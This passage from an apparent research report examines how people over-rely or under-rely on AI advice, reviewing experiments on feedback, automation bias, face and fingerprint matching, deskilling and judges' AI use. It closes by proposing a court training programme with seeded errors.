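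Suppose the debt software is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and an attorney accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. In the invented figures below, a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer, while feedback teaches her to recognise half of the wrong answers she used to accept.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Her correct decisions |
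|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| After a warning | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| After practice with feedback | 72 | 6 | 86 |

After the warning, she over-relies on the AI in two fewer cases but under-relies on it in eight more. A trainer who tested her only on cases where the AI was wrong would conclude that the warning had worked.

### A re-analysis of experiments with feedback

Most experiments on AI advice give people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026) reviewed the designs of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with no practice, about 30 cases and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.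 The rest averaged early and late cases together, which can hide learning.

The researchers then compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback. The table gives Hedges' *g*, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. The differences don't exactly equal one column minus the other because the researchers estimated them separately.

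| | With feedback | Without feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

When people saw explanations without feedback, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but the interval includes zero, so this is not firm evidence that working together beat the better of the two alone. There is stronger evidence that experiments with feedback had better results than those without it, at least when the AI explained its answers; feedback made no clear difference when it gave no explanations.

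Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. An attorney might notice, for example, that the software tends to be wrong when its explanation relies on an account summary instead of a signed contract. Without feedback, the same explanation might persuade her that the software is right.

These results are correlational. None of the 74 studies tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks or weaker AI systems. The researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the experiments, and the effects stayed in the same direction. This makes it less likely that any one of those features explains the results, but it doesn't rule out a combination of them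 or a factor nobody recorded.

The evidence on feedback also comes from few sources. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effects, compared with 148 for explanations alone. Of the 98 effects with feedback, 36 come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and logic problems. Participants in those experiments received feedback, but explanations still made them more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

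In three studies with case-by-case records, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals to go on. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports that Schemmer and colleagues, in an experiment with 100 participants, identified learning as an important step towards appropriate reliance. A direct test would give everyone the same cases and the same AI, randomly assign people to receive feedback or not, and then compare how they handle new cases.

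### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologists Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer distinguish between kind learning environments, where experience leads people to accurate conclusions, and wicked ones, where it misleads them or teaches them little. Berger and colleagues explain that people learn more easily when feedback is accurate and prompt and when they can see features of a case that predict the answer.

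Visible features matter because they let people learn where a system tends to fail. Suppose the debt software is wrong on 5 of 100 files, and an attorney learns the right answer after each one. If all 5 errors are among the 20 files with resold debt, she can learn to check those files and accept the rest. If she can see no pattern in the errors, feedback teaches her only that the software is right 95 per cent of the time. Unless she can find the errors by checking the evidence, her best response is then to accept everything, and more practice won't change that.

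Feedback can also be prompt and accurate but one-sided. Creditors complain when an attorney wrongly rejects a claim, but most debtors never respond, even when she wrongly approves one. If she hears only the complaints, she will see only evidence that she is too strict, and she may learn to approve more files even if she already approves too many. Border officers likewise hear from the travellers they wrongly stop but not from the impostors they let through.

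Bail decisions are hard to learn from for several reasons. A judge may wait months to learn whether a released defendant came to court, and she never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. One released defendant who commits a serious crime may also influence her more than a hundred who cause no trouble. Experience on the bench is therefore a poor substitute for practice cases with known answers.

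### Experiencing the system's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with letting them experience its failures. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

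All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled most of the 14 faults correctly, but it missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and experienced missed faults |
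|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Most students who had only been warned were unprepared for the first fault the aid missed. After that, they did almost as well as the others, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found, in *Misuse of automation*, that an aid's failures affected people's later use of it more than a period in which it worked well.

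But students who had seen the aid miss faults were no better than the other group at catching its wrong diagnosis. They had learned to watch for missing alarms, but did not check the aid's diagnoses any more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not keep a closer watch while the aid was silent.

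Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function that people will rely on. An attorney who has practised only on software that misreads dates may not think to check whether it has missed a page. The experiment was small and tested students on the same day as their training, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Checking more would not have prevented every error. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the displays they needed to prove it wrong, but they misjudged the evidence or gave the aid's opinion too much weight. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. However, the results for missed faults show that the right experience can reduce some of the errors this bias causes.

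### Teaching people where a system errs

People may not see a pattern in a few chance failures, so some researchers choose which examples they see. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested this with 150 online workers, who could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics, such as soccer or politics, and always wrong on others.

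One group of 50 people first worked through nine examples. After each, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples, then wrote down a rule about when to use the AI. Another group of 50 had no lessons, but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it. The two groups scored almost the same on how closely their answers matched the right ones, at 58.2 with lessons and 57.6 without. This is a demanding comparison for the lessons because the untaught group had more information during the test.

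People who had the lessons scored about 10 points higher on the questions they answered themselves, but about 7 points lower on those they left to the AI. Only 25 of the 50 had written down the right rules. Some rules were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians. Those who found the right rules scored 62.8 and the others 53.5. This gap suggests that learning the right rules helps, but people who work them out may also be better at answering questions.

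The same research group then tried giving people the rules directly. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) built the lessons in four steps.

1. Collect people's own answers, the AI's answers and a record of when people choose to use the AI.
2. Find groups of similar cases where people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less.
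3. Have a language model describe each group in words, such as clear highways at night, and correct the description when it fits the wrong cases.
4. Let the learner try a case from each group, tell her who was right, and then show her the description, the advice for that group and more examples.

Learners repeated the lessons they got wrong. The researchers tested the method on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and on answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Everyone saw a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on different kinds of case. Some participants also saw the advice for each group of cases on the screen during the test. The table shows the share of correct answers.

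| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
| People with AI, advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, full lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

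On traffic lights, the full lessons raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points compared with no lessons, and people decided in about 6 seconds instead of 8. People and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other gains on traffic lights was statistically significant. On exam questions, the lessons had no effect, and showing the advice on screen without lessons may have made people do worse.

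The group that received only practice and feedback nearly provides the missing test of outcome feedback. It did about 3 points better than the group with no lessons, which could be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than familiarise people with the task. However, the practice-only group and the group given the full lessons differed by only about 2 points, which could also be chance, and the researchers used different methods to choose each group's practice examples. The experiment is better evidence that the full lessons helped on one task than that the written rules caused the improvement.

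Differences between the tasks might explain the null result. People and the AI were equally good at spotting traffic lights, so knowing which to follow in each situation was valuable. On the exam questions, the AI was 20 points better than people alone. Even without lessons, people who used the AI did slightly better than it did alone, so there may have been little left to teach them.

### Courses in AI literacy

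Courses in AI literacy usually teach how AI works, what it does well and where it fails, but their effect on reliance is less certain. In a 2025 experiment, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high-school students a short text about AI and its limits before they solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). The text did not clearly reduce over-reliance on the wrong suggestions, and it increased under-reliance, because students who had read it ignored more of the right ones.

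*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Students who regulate their use better may ask better questions or check more answers, but they don't necessarily accept fewer wrong answers.

Many courses measure their success with a questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model as an exercise scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The largest gain was in understanding data. But the two groups hardly differed in their scores on AI ethics or in how they rated their own ability to recognise persuasion by AI. People can gain knowledge of AI without feeling better prepared for a particular risk, and these scores don't measure how they would respond to a wrong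 answer from an AI system.

Every doctor in the trial described earlier had taken a 20-hour AI course, so the trial could not show whether the course helped them reject wrong recommendations. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random which doctors take the course, then test both groups on right and wrong recommendations.

### Selecting people instead of training them

An employer could also look for people who already use advice well. Face matching suits this approach because people differ widely in skill and most training helps them little. In one online test, 160 volunteers judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the verdicts of a simulated recognition system, which was right on 95 per cent of pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 82 per cent alone to 91 per cent with the system. With its help, 74 volunteers matched or beat the system's accuracy, and 15 of them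 got every pair right.

Some of the 15 volunteers with perfect scores were probably lucky. But if all 160 had been equally good at using the verdicts, only about three or four would have had a perfect score by chance, so the differences between people seem to be real. An employer who wanted to find the best operators would still need a longer test, because each volunteer saw only two wrong verdicts, too few to measure how well one person catches errors.

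Unaided skill only roughly predicted which volunteers would match or beat the system. Those who did had averaged 86 per cent alone, and the others 79 per cent, with a large overlap between the groups. Selecting people for their trust in the system is riskier. People who trusted it gained more overall, because most of its verdicts were right. But on the pairs where its verdict was wrong, they were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who did not trust it, even though the two groups had been equally good at such pairs without the verdicts. Hiring the most trusting people would therefore raise average accuracy, but they would catch fewer of the system's errors.

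Professional experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024) compared 28 professionals, most of them forensic facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age. Participants judged 40 pairs of faces, saw an AI label of "same" or "different" for each, and could then change their answer. Half the labels were wrong, and participants did not know how reliable the AI was.

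| | AI label right | AI label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% |

Professionals were clearly more accurate when the labels were right, but the difference was not significant when the labels were wrong. They also trusted the labels less and changed their answers less often, so scepticism alone did not protect them from wrong labels. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm from wrong labels, as with the radiologists who rated mammograms. The result suggests employers should test how people perform with wrong advice instead of assuming that skilled people will reject it.

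An office can combine selection and training by choosing people with good unaided judgement and then teaching them where its software fails. Selection is harder in a small office with little choice of staff, and neither approach helps if people later lose the skill they need to catch the software's errors.

### Loss of unaided skill

People who rely on AI may get less practice at judging cases themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, doctors used the AI in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date.

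The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a fall after allowing for patients' age and sex, and they suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

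The study was observational, and critics pointed to other changes that could explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the records did not capture. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter.

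The third row of the table is another reason for caution. Trials have generally found that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate before AI was introduced. Doctors may have lost some skill that the AI only partly made up for, but heavier workloads or healthier patients could equally have reduced detection in both groups. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, so a change in attention seems more likely than a loss of knowledge.

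Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a related effect in a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised maths with or without GPT-4 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). Students who used an ordinary chat version did much better during practice, but once they had to work alone, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. These students were failing to acquire a skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have been losing one, so the experiment is more relevant to trainee lawyers and junior doctors than to experienced ones.

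To test whether professionals lose skill, researchers would need to take AI away from some regular users and compare them with similar people who had never had it. This comparison measures the skilling effect, as Wang and Baiocchi define it, and requires many participants. An office that only wants to monitor its own staff would have to score about 1,100 files from before the software arrived and another 1,100 that staff completed without it afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent.

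## Training and testing for courts, lawyers and forensic examiners

Many judges already use AI tools without any training from their courts. In December 2025, a team led from Northwestern University emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and that 22 per cent used one daily or weekly. Of those who answered the question about training, only 39 per cent recalled their court administration offering it, and 29 per cent had attended.

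Judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the survey could overstate how many use it. The estimate also depends on which question is used. When asked what they used AI for, 51 per cent said they did not use it in their work, although only 38 per cent had said they never used any of the listed tools. Some judges who had tried a tool once or twice presumably did not count that as using it.

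UNESCO surveyed 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries in late 2023. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that 44 per cent had used AI at work, half of them only occasionally. *Asia-Pacific risks widening justice gaps without action*, a summary from the United Nations Development Programme, reports that only 9 per cent had received any institutional training or guidance. The share who had received training may have been lower, since some people may have received only written guidance. Courts may have trained more people since 2023.

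Training only judges would miss many of the people who use AI in a court. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that the two federal judges mentioned earlier, whose decisions contained AI errors, attributed those errors to a clerk and an intern. Some judges in the Northwestern survey did not know whether their staff used AI.

### What existing courses teach

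Most courses for judges and lawyers teach general knowledge about AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a model curriculum that gives judges basic knowledge of digital technology and encourages an ethical, legal and critical approach to it. UNESCO and the University of Oxford offer a free online course on AI and the rule of law. Participants receive a certificate of completion, according to *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course*, a notice from SUFE, a university in Shanghai.

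New York court policy requires AI training for all judges and staff, and bar associations run courses for lawyers. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examined the state's rules and guidance on AI and found that they require training, checklists and careful review, but provide no evidence of how often the tools make mistakes in legal work or how often reviewers catch them. Without that evidence, trainers cannot tell lawyers which outputs most need checking.

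Colombia's judiciary offered a much longer course in 2024, with 50 hours of teaching for 1,400 judges and staff. Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed the participants near the start and at the end. In the first survey, 63 per cent said they knew little or nothing about AI, while in the second 85 per cent reported moderate or high familiarity. The share who used generative AI for work rose from 26 to 44 per cent. Among chatbot users, the share who said they verified and corrected the answers rose by 11 percentage points.

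Nobody tested participants on outputs with known mistakes, so these answers don't establish that they became better at catching errors. Only 824 people answered the second survey, compared with 1,391 for the first, and the researchers could not match each person's answers between the two. Greater use also creates more errors to catch. If 44 people in 100 use AI instead of 26, and each uses it equally often, the share of errors they miss has to fall from 50 to about 30 per cent to keep the number of missed errors the same.

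*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, 71 per cent of whom said they had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had never seen one. Seeing the fabrications may have made them more careful, just as the engineering students became more careful after their automated aid missed faults. But careful students are also more likely to discover fabrications.

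### Courses tested on people's work

A few researchers have measured what people do after a course instead of how they feel about it. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 Pakistani courts to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that answers legal questions with citations, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Comparing the first two groups can separate the effect of the JudgeGPT training from the effect of the tool itself.

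The specific training consisted of six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that after 487 judges had completed it, the median district resolved 6.3 per cent more cases and appeal rates fell slightly. The 6.3 per cent combines the effects of the tool and the training. The researchers also assessed the quality of judgments, but they could not feasibly have legal experts grade large numbers of them. Appeal rates are a weak substitute because they miss errors that a party doesn't notice or can't afford to appeal.

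Face comparison training can be tested more strictly, because researchers can use photographs of people whose identities they know. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses for police, border and passport staff and tested four of them. They had participants match faces before and after the course, and compared their progress with that of people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

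| Course | People trained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half-day course | 204 staff of an Australian agency | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three-day course | 32 British police officers and staff | Small gain on a standard test, none on images typical of casework |

After the half-day course, 93 per cent of trainees believed they had improved. After the three-day course, police staff were right on 72 per cent of the casework pairs, compared with 71 per cent for untrained students. A court or police force that judged these courses by trainees' satisfaction would have kept paying for them.

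The evidence against the short courses is stronger than the evidence against the three-day course, which was tested on few trainees and with students, instead of other police staff, as the control group. The tests measured unaided comparison, so they don't show whether a course could help people check the output of recognition software.

All 11 courses included practical exercises with feedback, so feedback does not guarantee that people learn. What they practise also matters. Those 11 courses taught facial anatomy in general, whereas *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* describes a course that taught novices to focus on ears and on marks such as scars and moles. Professional examiners' ratings of these features had best predicted whether two photographs showed the same person. This course improved novices' accuracy by 6 per cent, almost half of the examiners'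 advantage over them.

Fingerprint training has had similarly uneven results. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* reports that new trainees who had taken a five-week full-time course were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones, only more reluctant to declare a match. Trainees with about three and a half years' experience were roughly as accurate as qualified experts. Yet in *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, a five-and-a-half-minute module improved novices' accuracy, mainly on prints from different people. The same kind of module did not improve face comparison, so a method that works for one kind of evidence needs a new test before a laboratory uses it for another.

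### Which legal questions have a right answer

Towler and colleagues could test the courses in comparing faces because they knew who was in each photograph. But many legal questions have no agreed right answer, or none that becomes known in time to learn from it.

| Question | What a trainer can check the answer against | What training can aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Do two faces or fingerprints match? | Practice pairs from known people | Catching wrong outputs and accepting right ones |
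| Does a cited case exist and support the argument? | A legal database and the text of the case | Catching wrong outputs and accepting right ones |
| Does the file prove a date or another statutory requirement? | The file, as labelled by several independent reviewers | Catching wrong outputs and accepting right ones |
| Will a defendant return to court if released on bail? | Court records months later, for released defendants only | Well-calibrated forecasts |
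| What sentence is right, or is this witness credible? | No agreed standard | Accurate facts, sound reasons and independence from the AI's suggestion |

Errors can go unnoticed even when an answer can be checked. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a binding decision that a memo fails to mention. Omissions are harder to check, but a trainer who deletes an important case from a sound memo knows what is missing, and can measure how often lawyers notice the gap and how long they take to find it.

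For bail, a trainer could give judges the files of past defendants who were released, ask them to estimate the chance that each failed to appear, and then reveal what happened. Judges could learn whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk, but the lesson may not apply to defendants who were jailed, because of the selective labels problem. The exercise also can't establish how much risk justifies jailing someone.

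Trainers can measure how much an AI draft influences judges' sentences, even though no feedback can show a judge that she chose the right one. Suppose two randomly chosen groups of judges receive the same case with AI drafts that differ only in the sentence they propose, 12 months in one and 24 in the other. If the groups impose 15 and 21 months on average, the 12-month difference between the drafts has produced a 6-month difference between their sentences. Training could aim to shrink that gap, because the higher proposal adds no facts about the offender.

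It might help to have judges decide a case before they see an AI draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey, told Wu that he sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Parts of these decisions also have right answers. For example, a judge who assesses a witness's credibility from an AI summary can check it against the transcript, and a trainer can test whether she notices errors in the summary.

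### Practice with seeded errors

Where answers can be checked, a court could train its attorneys with seeded errors, which are wrong AI outputs that a trainer places among right ones. Natural errors are too rare and too hard to identify. If the debt software is wrong on 2 per cent of questions, an attorney has to answer 60/0.02 = 3,000 questions to meet 60 errors. Someone also has to identify those errors. If three reviewers label every question, as in the default-judgment trial, they have to make 9,000 judgements. At the 49 seconds that unaided students took for each requirement, this would take more than 120 hours.

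With seeded errors, the trainer already knows which outputs are wrong and can place 60 of them among 240 questions. Fewer would give an unreliable picture of an individual. If an attorney catches a share *p* of *n* errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Errors in the test | Margin around a catch rate of 80% | Questions needed if 2% of outputs are wrong | Questions needed if 25% are wrong |
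|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points either way | 1,000 | 80 |
| 60 | 10 points either way | 3,000 | 240 |
| 240 | 5 points either way | 12,000 | 960 |

An attorney who catches 16 of 20 errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 62 to 98 per cent. If she catches 48 of 60, the range narrows to about 70 to 90 per cent.

The programme below is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of its steps separately, but the numbers of questions and the six-month interval are only suggestions.

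| Step | What attorneys do | Evidence or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | Answer 60 questions without the software | Evidence: Towler and colleagues used tests before training to measure change |
| Random assignment | Half join the programme, and half take an ordinary AI course of the same length | Evidence: this is the standard way to isolate a course's effect, and the Pakistani trial used it |
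| Practice with seeded errors | Judge 120 outputs, 30 of them wrong, covering every known type of failure | Partly evidence: it worked for missed faults in a small experiment with engineering students, but is a proposal for legal work |
| Immediate feedback | See the right answer after each decision, and the passage that settles it | Partly evidence: results elsewhere are promising but mixed, and the short face courses failed despite feedback |
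| Test on new cases | Both groups judge 240 new outputs, 60 of them wrong, without feedback | Evidence: trainees' own sense of improvement was misleading in the half-day face course |
| Retest after six months | Both groups judge another 240 outputs, and answer 60 new questions unaided | Proposal: the experiment with engineering students tested them only on the day of training |

At the speeds in the default-judgment trial, all this would take each attorney in the programme about eight hours, plus time to read the feedback. The unaided questions at the end would also give the court an early sign if attorneys were losing skill.

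A court can give each attorney fewer errors to find if it only wants to know whether the programme works, rather than how good each attorney is. Suppose 40 trained and 40 untrained attorneys take the test, and attorneys' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 60 errors per attorney, the court could measure the difference between the groups' average catch rates to within about 5 points. With 20 errors per attorney, the margin would be about 6 points, so recruiting more attorneys would help more than lengthening the test.

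The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, or lawyers will learn to catch mistakes that the software doesn't make. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provide suitable material for citations. They classified the citation errors in real court filings and inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs to test whether AI could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84 per cent, but its overall score implies that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better, but lawyers using such a checker would still need practice in telling correct warnings from false ones.

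### Whether seeded errors teach too much suspicion

In this programme, one in four practice outputs is wrong, compared with one in 50 at work. Attorneys might therefore come to expect too many errors at work and reject correct outputs.

An experiment on fingerprints shows that the frequency of errors can have this kind of effect. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) asked 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, to judge 100 pairs of prints. For some participants, 10 of the pairs came from different people, and for others 50 did.

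| Error | 10 non-matching pairs in 100 | 50 non-matching pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Called a non-matching pair a match | 70% | 45% |
| Called a matching pair a non-match | 13% | 29% |

People who saw more non-matching pairs caught more of them but also rejected more true matches. Their ability to tell the two apart did not change significantly, and the students were as susceptible to this shift as the novices. Participants learned after every pair whether they were right. This feedback did not prevent the shift and may have contributed to it by teaching them which answer was more common. The experiment involved no AI, but a practice set full of wrong AI outputs could plausibly change attorneys' behaviour in the same way.

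Suppose training raises the share of wrong outputs an attorney catches from 50 to 80 per cent, but also raises the share of correct outputs she rejects from 2 to 5 per cent.

| | Her mistakes before training | Her mistakes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Practice test: 60 wrong outputs and 180 right ones | 34 | 21 |
| Ordinary work: 20 wrong outputs and 980 right ones | 30 | 53 |

The training looks successful on the test, but she makes more mistakes at work. For every 1,000 outputs, she catches 6 more errors but rejects 29 more right answers. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does at least about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true of a wrongful judgment against a debtor, but probably not of a misread address. The court should therefore measure both rates, as Williams recommends, and recalculate the results using the error rate that attorneys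 encounter at work.

Trainers can also reward attorneys for checking the evidence rather than for rejecting the AI's answers. An attorney who doubts a payment date and checks the page loses a few seconds, but she won't reject a correct date unless she misreads the page. This helps less with fingerprints or faces, where the evidence itself is hard to judge.

Some added suspicion may be useful because, as described earlier, people tend to miss rare errors. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports the same problem among security professionals who check identity documents. Growns and colleagues note that warning people and slowing their responses have largely failed to fix it, but occasional bursts of cases in which targets are common have reduced it in other visual tasks. They propose that forensic laboratories mix test samples with known answers into ordinary casework without telling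 examiners which ones are tests.

A court could adapt this by giving each attorney one test file a day. An attorney who reviews 100 files a day would see 60 seeded errors in about three months, and the overall error rate would hardly change. The court would need to build the test files from closed cases, tell attorneys that such files exist, and remove each one before anyone could issue a judgment from it. It is untested whether this would keep attorneys alert without making them reject more sound claims, so the court should first try it with a randomly chosen half of its staff.
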